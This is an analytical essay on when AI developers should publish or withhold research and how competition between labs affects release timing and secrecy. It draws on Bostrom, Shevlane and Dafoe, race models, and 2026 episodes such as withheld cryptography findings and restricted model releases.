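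DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and released it on 11 November. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that the code was for non-commercial use only and that academics had to apply for the weights, which took two or three days. If biosecurity was a real concern, vetting applicants for the weights in May would have addressed some of it. The six-month wait mainly protected a business, and in the meantime biologists had to take much of the paper on trust.

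The protesters also wanted to build on the work, which a website doesn't allow, no matter how many people can use it. Other researchers had modified AlphaFold 2's open code to design proteins and to predict how several proteins fit together.

When methods are public, researchers can quickly build on one another's work. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Each record comes with its training program, so the next contestant can start from the best method found so far. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3. Muon, a procedure they invented for adjusting a model's weights, later proved useful for training much larger models.

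PowerCool, the training method that OpenAI disclosed by accident in 2026, spread through this contest. It controls how the size of a model's adjustments shrinks towards the end of training. Entrants in this version of the contest compete to reach a fixed level of performance in the fewest training steps. According to OpenAI, the later records that cite PowerCool run from 3,030 steps down to 2,890. Judging by the serial numbers on submissions, at most 12 others came between OpenAI's and the record that Claude Opus 4.7 set using the method. Prime Intellect, the company that entered Opus, described its results on 14 May, two months before OpenAI explained the disclosure. When a method is this easy to try, a developer that publishes it by mistake has very little time to withdraw it before others use it.

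Expensive methods probably spread more slowly. METR (2026) warns that training a model with 124 million parameters on eight chips is very different from training one with more than 100 billion. The contest's records also include only ideas that worked. Prime Intellect found that AI agents were very good at tuning and combining existing methods but struggled to think of new ones. The agents needed people's published records to keep improving. Open methods may therefore be most useful to companies that can run thousands of agents on them, which the poorest laboratories can seldom do.

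Poorer laboratories gain more from published results that need little computing to use, such as mathematical proofs and AlphaFold's free database of protein structures. A method for training a frontier model is of little practical use to a university that can't afford the chips.

Some supporters of openness worry most about concentrated power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks that proprietary systems will soon control much of what people see and read. He considers this a much greater near-term danger than any catastrophe from misused open-source AI. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone has AI, no small group can have an AI superpower. Publishing methods makes it harder for one company to monopolise a discovery, but it spreads power only among people with enough computers to use the methods,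 and some of those people may be dangerous.

### Bostrom on opening early and closing late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what would happen if AI developers shared more of their work. In his view, the effects depend on what they share and how far ahead one looks.

He expected openness to do good in the short term. Software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people benefit. But he thought the effect would be small, because Google, Facebook and other leading developers already published much of their research.

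The effect on progress is less clear in the medium term. A company earns less from an idea that rivals can copy immediately, so it may invest less in research. But it still gets a head start, and doing original research helps its staff understand other people's. Publishing also attracts talented researchers who want to build a reputation. Bostrom concludes that a developer that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, but a rule requiring everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

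Bostrom's long-term worry is about superintelligence. If every developer has the same science and code, the race becomes closer, and the leader may have no time for safety. He imagines a developer that needs another six months, after its AI is otherwise finished, to build and test a way of controlling it. A developer with only a month's lead must skip this work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

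Bostrom accepts Musk's point that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubts that having many powerful AIs would keep people safe. AIs built from the same public code might all share the same flaw. And if some future weapon is cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against, having more independent developers makes it more likely that one of them will use it. On the other hand, openness may bring the benefits of advanced AI sooner. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want that, because almost 1% of people die each year.

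A developer might therefore share its science and code while advanced AI is far off and stop as it gets close. Early publications would have spread through the field anyway by the time the race became dangerous. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it chooses can't credibly promise to share the final benefits, so early openness does little to reassure people who fear a monopoly.

By Bostrom's reasoning, frontier developers have good grounds to keep their most powerful training methods private in 2026. But secrecy hasn't given any of them a lead as long as the six months in his example. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other. Staff who change jobs still take closed methods with them, as Bostrom noted, and rivals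 with similar models and computers may make the same discoveries.

Bostrom is much more confident about other kinds of openness. He considers sharing safety methods "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capability, so they can easily fool themselves about it, which makes outside criticism especially valuable. He also welcomes openness about a project's goals and how its owners govern it. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may alarm rivals into going faster. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), a response to an earlier version of his paper, also asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

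### DeepMind's publication rules

Secrecy meant to protect a training method can easily extend to findings that would make AI safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews for publishing research and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

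Google's researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and the company's rivals built their chatbots on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reported that one researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind now publishing the transformer paper "for general use". The episode shows how much one paper can contribute to the field, but it also gives a company a strong reason to withhold its next idea of that kind.

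According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company also held back results that made Google's models look weak and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Withholding these findings is much harder to defend. When a researcher finds a weakness in a rival's model, the usual practice in computer security is to warn the rival privately, wait for a fix and then publish. Keeping quiet leaves the rival's customers exposed. The accounts come from unnamed scientists and don't establish how often this happened, but they suggest that a general embargo is a poor way to handle safety findings.

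The rules may also have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. Researchers at Zeki, which compiled the figures, think the tighter rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But Anthropic also keeps much of its training private, so the freedom to publish can't be the whole explanation.

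### When publication helps defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied whether publishing a piece of research causes more misuse than it prevents, a narrower question than Bostrom's. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so a publication that fails their test can still be worthwhile overall.

They first consider what attackers gain from publication. Some attackers would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. Others couldn't understand it, or lack the money and skills to apply it. Publication most helps attackers between these groups, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups would like to misuse a method. If 10 would soon find it anyway and 60 couldn't use it, publication helps the other 30.

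How many groups a publication helps depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps groups that were close to finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, and weights help those that can't afford to train a model. A developer can therefore reduce misuse by publishing an insight without the code or weights, though others may soon produce their own.

Publishing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, have people available to work on it, and have a good defence that they can put into use cheaply. These conditions often hold in software. Programmers can usually repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, because software has so many flaws. Publishing after a short private warning therefore tends to help defenders.

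People who wanted OpenAI to release GPT-2 quickly compared the release to the disclosure of software flaws. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who rebuilt the model, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI waited several months.

Shevlane and Dafoe think software is a poor guide for publishing AI research because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used an AI imitation of a chief executive's voice to deceive someone by phone. An automatic update can't change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. A program that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a published detector to improve their fakes.

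They also give the physical example of a researcher who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every building that used one, at considerable cost. The attack was available as soon as it was published, but buildings could be protected only as fast as locksmiths could replace their systems.

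They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The argument is sound for voice fraud but weaker for AI systems that can help write fixes as well as attacks. AI has also changed both edges of the Goldilocks zone since 2020. A less skilled attacker can now ask a model to turn a paper into working code, which makes publication more dangerous. But a skilled attacker with a strong model may rediscover the result without the paper, which makes withholding it less useful. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

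Shevlane and Dafoe reject another argument researchers often make, that publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They point out that if every laboratory reasoned this way, all would publish and each would blame the others, so they recommend asking what policy the whole field should follow.

### The encryption findings of late 2026

In cryptography, the mathematics of codes, a discovery can be a method of attack. Researchers have still published attacks for decades, because people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it.

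In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) followed that tradition. It described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put no one at risk.

Outsiders could also check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can test a full attack, such as the one on HAWK, by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. Checking the AES result is harder. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert must still make sure it proves the right statement.

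In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly. The statement confirmed speculation, current by late November, that the laboratories had found something too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had offered a reason to suspect that they hadn't.

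The companies disclosed enough for defenders to act on. Organisations can protect themselves by switching to the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which its standards agency designed to withstand future quantum computers and which the weaknesses don't affect. The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected codes, and restricted access to the findings. They said there was no immediate threat, but they brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

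The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, reportedly wanted companies to do more than keep their cryptography research secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarised a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the government had made such a request, that Google had also reported progress to it, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The laboratories hadn't broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. But on 8 December, Barrett (2026), in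 *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for foundational work in cryptography, supports holding back dangerous details but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published the day before the companies' statement, Goldwasser (2026) argued that codes are strong because generations of researchers have attacked them openly, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a financial interest in continued work on cryptography. However, the two companies' separate discoveries support her second point, because if two teams could find weaknesses within months, a third may be able to.

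A pause would still make sense if the main danger were theft, because a method can't be stolen from a company's computers if nobody has worked it out. But a pause would stop defenders from learning which codes are failing, and it would bind only the companies that agreed to it. The case for Goldwasser's position over the NSA's reported one is stronger if the laboratories can protect their findings.

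Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions help explain why announcing the danger but withholding the methods was a reasonable compromise. A good defence exists, but banks, hospitals and governments will need years to install it everywhere. Meanwhile, a hostile state might have the computers to carry out an attack but not the mathematical idea behind it, which would put it in the Goldilocks zone. The announcement hints to such a state that an attack may exist, but without a warning few organisations would hurry to replace encryption that seemed to work.

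The drawback of the compromise is that cryptographers outside the companies and the government can't confirm the findings or look for mistakes in them. If the companies had a complete attack, they could prove it without revealing how it works, for example by recovering a secret key that outsiders had created as a test. A partial weakness is harder to demonstrate this way, so the companies would have to show it to independent experts in confidence.

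### Credit for a CRISPR-like discovery

A dispute over closed work also arose in biology in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude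 on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. Two teams searching the same public databases may find the same enzymes, just as two laboratories found weaknesses in encryption. The dispute is hard to settle because the relevant records are private. Anthropic knows what instructions its staff gave the agents, what the agents did and what data Claude learned from, but outsiders can see only the announcement. The Copenhagen team had also kept its work private, as scientists normally do before publication, so it had no dated paper to cite.

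In the speedrun, by contrast, Claude Opus credited the OpenAI method it had used, and anyone could trace the idea through the earlier entries. If Anthropic published the agents' instructions and a full record of the search, biologists could judge how much Claude had done by itself. An independent examiner could check the training data without making users' conversations public. Without an arrangement like this, researchers may stop discussing unfinished work with commercial models and lose a tool that might have helped them. Nothing about this discovery suggests that keeping the search record secret prevents misuse.

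### How long to wait

A delay protects people only while they are preparing a defence and the attackers still don't have the method. If defenders need m months and a given group of attackers would need r months to find the method, then

useful delay = the smaller of m and r

For an ordinary software flaw, m might be one month and r six. After one month the repair is in place, and further secrecy achieves little. With the encryption findings, the companies' own repairs should take at most about seven months from December 2026, but the rest of the world may need several years. Suppose others need three years and a well-equipped state would rediscover the weakness in one. Secrecy then protects them from that state for only the first year, and the best way to shorten the remaining two years of exposure is to help them switch faster. Withholding the method for longer would still be worthwhile,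 because less capable attackers would take longer to rediscover the weakness.

The following delays are rough judgements and apply to the attack method or technical details. Defenders should usually hear about a danger much sooner.

| Kind of finding | What people can do during a delay | Sensible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or protein structure with no plausible misuse | Check it | Days or weeks |
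| Fault in an AI model | Repair the model and test the repair | Weeks |
| Ordinary software flaw | Write and distribute a repair | About a month |
| Weakness in widely used encryption | Move important systems to new standards | One to several years |
| Method for making frontier models much more capable | Improve safety, if rivals don't have the method | Months, with regular review |
| Instructions for a weapon with no good defence | Look for a defence | Indefinite |

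Delaying publication is hardest to judge when the finding is a method for making models more capable. There is no single attack to defend against, and the delay helps only if the developer uses its lead for safety. A company could withhold such a method for purely commercial reasons and call this caution. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if the company stated in advance what work it would do during the delay and what would end it.

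DeepMind's embargo, as newspapers described it, lasted six months whatever the paper contained. Anthropic and OpenAI did link their decision to a defence, and gave a date for protecting their own systems. But they gave no date for publishing the methods, and didn't explain who would decide that enough of the internet had become safe.

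## How competition changes release dates and secrecy

A company can abandon a sensible delay when a rival releases first. In the Stanford talk that McDowell published, Hassabis said that AI developers are in a prisoners' dilemma. He said that taking longer to make a model safer is harder than releasing it to see what happens, so "a defector has some advantage". In the original puzzle, police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

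### Two developers, one choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each built a model that needs more safety work. Each can wait or release now. The table shows their scores for each outcome, with A's first. Higher scores are better.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. This can happen even if they agree completely about the danger.

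Suppose a government takes 2 points from any company that releases alone. A lone releaser then gets 2 instead of 4, so if A expects B to wait, A should wait too. If A expects B to release, A should still release, because 2 is better than 1. The game now has two *Nash equilibria*, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Both companies wait in one, and both release in the other, as before.

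Which outcome they reach depends on whether each trusts the other to wait. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A on average. Releasing is worth 2 to A whatever B does. So A should wait only if it thinks B is more likely than not to wait too.

Verification can provide that confidence. The penalty also depends on verification, because a company can skip safety tests without telling anyone, even though everyone notices a public release. If inspectors catch a lone cheat with probability q, cheating is worth 4 − 2q on average, which is less than 3 only when q is above one half. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a similar check, in which customers may find out that a team has been unsafe and stop using its products, leaving the market to the careful teams.

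A government could also penalise every early release, including joint ones. Releasing together would then be worth 0 to each company, and waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A law that requires every developer to pass a test before release works roughly like this if the government enforces it.

Developers face the choice again with each new model, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, choosing safe development moved a player forward one step, while choosing unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. But unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race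 lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choice. After these predictions failed, the researchers explored the data and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. Another experiment needs to confirm these exploratory findings. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, which gives a selfish developer even less reason to hold back.

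### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also cut only part of their safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to trade for speed.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

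A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster is

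1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

They derived longer formulas for the other two conditions, one in which each team knows only its own skill and one in which every team knows the skills of all teams. The table shows the results of the three formulas with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
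| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, the risk rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, though the percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the right value of μ for AI. Companies could therefore lower the risk by merging or by agreeing to share the rewards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study one such agreement, in which developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits.

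The risk also rises as the teams learn more. For example, if there are two teams, enmity is 1, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3, then the second team can overtake a leader whose safety level is above 0.3 by dropping enough of its own precautions. If the leader's safety level is exactly 0.3, the second team could draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it stops competing. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team had known the gap, cutting precautions would have meant a definite loss of safety for a small and uncertain gain in the chance of winning, and with these numbers both would have chosen complete safety.

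There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, a race in which every team knows all the teams' skill can be safer than one in which each knows only its own. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that had to take risks.

The result depends on strong assumptions. There is only one race, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams choose once and can't make agreements or punish one another. Real companies release a series of models, and a company that is behind one month may lead the next.

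### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the model. In their version a team that is ahead will probably win, but it might not. How much a lead helps depends on a number m, the *decisiveness* of the race. If one team leads by d after subtracting safety from skill, its chance of winning is

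1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 50.

In this version, the race is usually safer when teams know each other's skill than when each knows only its own. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead almost settles the race. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it does so once m passes about 6. The race is still at least as safe when teams don't know even their own skill as when each knows only its own, but developers can hardly be ignorant of their own models.

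The Cold War illustrates how information about a rival's progress can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Americans discovered that they were close behind, sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

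Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. The revised assumption describes AI better, because a company in third place can still lose control of an agent or sell a model that helps criminals.

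Whether AI companies should know more about one another's progress therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is. Small leads in chatbots have not been very decisive, since companies have repeatedly lost the lead and regained it. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few weeks could matter far more, and news that a rival is close would become more dangerous.

### Claude waits and ChatGPT appears

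Anthropic delayed a release on its own in 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training its first Claude chatbot that summer, but Amodei chose to continue internal safety tests rather than release it. He feared that a release would set off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

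In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that "probably the world gained a few months", NDTV reported. He also thought that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. In the game, this corresponds to a payoff of 1 for Anthropic and 4 for OpenAI. Amodei made the same comparison, telling Perrigo that he didn't want to be in "this impossible prisoner's dilemma".

The delay might have gained more time if Anthropic's work had stayed secret. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report based on people familiar with the matter, says OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

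If this account is right, the rumour sped up the race by about as many months as Anthropic's restraint had delayed it. OpenAI was rushing to beat a company that had chosen to wait, much as the United States had raced against missiles that the Soviet Union didn't have. OpenAI might have hurried less if Anthropic had announced that it was waiting and let somebody confirm it. But OpenAI would also have learned from the announcement that a rival had a chatbot worth holding back.

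### Google's code red

Google had waited longer than Anthropic. When it announced its language model LaMDA in 2021, it warned that people could misuse the model and that it might repeat biased or misleading information (Fortune, 2023). By January 2023, Google had let only a small number of people use a LaMDA chatbot, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald.

ChatGPT put much more pressure on Google to release AI products because it appeared to threaten Google's $149 billion search business. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for meetings on AI strategy, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. Google also changed its standards. It still gave priority to accuracy and safety in its planned search chatbot, but for other products it aimed to reduce problems such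 as hate and misinformation, not necessarily prevent them.

Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report, describes how competition affected the release of Bard, Google's first public chatbot. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness. Employees who tested Bard found that its instructions for landing an aircraft would often have caused the pilot to crash. In February 2023 one of them asked the company not to launch Bard, calling it "worse than useless" in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

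In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it. She said she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards. Google opened Bard to the public later that month, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

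Google had thus held back a public chatbot for well over a year. Fortune reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, so the wait hadn't removed some serious faults from the technology. The caution also hampered Google's engineers, according to a former employee, who told Bloomberg that before the code red they sometimes had to try out ideas on other companies' models because they couldn't get access to Google's own. The caution may have spared the public a bad chatbot in 2021, but Google had done too little with the time to be ready when a rival released its chatbot.

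*A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in value after Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement. Hassabis hopes for more market pressure of this kind. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he predicts that banks, insurers and health companies will demand guarantees about how an AI system behaves, so the market will reward reliable developers. Customers probably will reward reliability when they can see a fault and are harmed by it themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for precautions against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

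### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI delayed GPT-4 while it rushed out ChatGPT, spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one reason for the delay was that a race between AI developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI development.

GPT-4 became safer during those six months. An early version gave examples when asked how to kill as many people as possible with only a dollar, and explained how to hide self-harm. The released version refused both requests. OpenAI chose these examples to illustrate particular risks, so they don't show how often the safeguards worked.

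OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months or announcing the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra wait. Google and Anthropic were by then preparing their own chatbots, and both launched them that same month.

OpenAI held back its strongest system for six months of testing, as a cautious developer should, but releasing ChatGPT in the middle of that period undid much of the delay's benefit to the wider race. Although ChatGPT ran on an older model, competitors reacted more to its popularity than to the model's age. To avoid provoking rivals, a developer would have to restrain all its products, not only its strongest system.

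### Restricted and rapid releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that build or protect important software, and withheld it from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair those flaws before attackers had a similar model. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network.

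In September, rival OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, and by December the model had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. So the restriction gave defenders a head start of at most about five months. They could use that time to repair software, and a repair made in May would still protect people in September. Claude's delay in 2022 didn't help outsiders in this way, because they couldn't prepare for a model they didn't know about.

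Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, was available only to selected users when it took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places and Neon was third.

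The brief limit on Carbon seems unlikely to have achieved anything beyond ordinary testing, and it didn't slow Google's rivals. With four models released in seven weeks, or about one every two weeks, outside experts running the 30-day tests that Hassabis has proposed would start on the next model before finishing the last.

Hassabis had told Fortune in February that he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google, by which he meant taking calculated risks and releasing things fast. He would still have preferred a slower field. The two views are consistent because, in the game, a player who wants both sides to wait should still release if he expects the other side to.

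### Faster products, closed methods

Competition gives AI developers a reason to release products they would once have withheld and to keep secret the methods they would once have published. A company earns money from a product only when customers can use it, but a rival can copy a published method without paying.

Google restricted publication of its AI research soon after ChatGPT appeared. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 Washington Post report, says that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that February to publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products. DeepMind later imposed a six-month embargo on some papers. Researchers who had joined Google expecting to take part in open science left over the restrictions.

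Scientists have become more secretive in response to a race before. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how physicists published important results on nuclear fission while a bomb still seemed distant. American scientists started to conceal their work around 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable.

Secrecy can also spread inside a company, and when staff can't see plans or voice doubts freely, the company loses some early warnings of problems. Employees told Bloomberg that after the code red, Google separated the teams working on new AI features, which made it hard for other staff to see the whole plan. It also introduced rules for the mailing lists where people had voiced their doubts. Google said the rules were meant to reduce toxic messages, but several employees thought they were meant to police speech.

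Rivals learn from each product release how capable a competitor is, but very little about how much safety work it did or skipped. If they see that they are close, they have a reason to hurry, and they rarely get the evidence of the competitor's caution that might let them relax. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, and that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

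Companies could improve the mix of openness and secrecy by letting outsiders confirm how long they test a model and what would make them stop, while keeping their training methods private. Embedded evaluators can confirm some of this. They help most if rivals also trust them, because in the game a company waits only when it believes the other will.

### Open-weight models from China

An agreement between American companies would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models, which are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Nobody can withdraw one of these models if it turns out to have a dangerous ability.

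Open-weight models limit how much a developer can protect the public by withholding a model. If they are six months behind, an American company that withholds a dangerous ability keeps it out of general circulation for six months at most. If the company waits nine months, the last three months of lost sales give the public no further protection from that ability. Waiting may still give the company time to make its own model behave well, a benefit that remains even after open-weight models catch up.

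Withholding a model may also lengthen the gap, because companies that are behind can train on the answers of models they have access to, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. They can't do this with a model that has no outside customers. The six-month gap therefore isn't fixed, and a company that releases quickly because others are catching up may be helping them.

If time is short, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months. It uses the AI Futures Project's judgements that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that any delay can last at most 12 months, because a rival would then have caught up. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months, so a developer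 with a limited lead should save most of it for the end. If it delays early, fairly harmless models, it could have no lead left when it needs one. The numbers are guesses, but the advice holds whenever danger rises steeply with capability.

American officials draw a different conclusion from China's progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He said that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Bessent assumes that China will release its products, and if he is right, his reasoning is sound. But China's leaders can reason the same way about the United States, and then neither side pauses and both predictions come true. His argument is also weaker against a short delay than a long one, because a company that is six months ahead can wait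 one month and still lead by five.

### Competition law

Even if every American company trusted the others, an agreement to delay releases might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to restrict output without considering whether it had benefits. Lawmakers had good reason to forbid such deals. If the three leading AI companies agreed to release nothing for six months, they could save money, keep prices up and deny customers a better model, whether or not they did any safety work.

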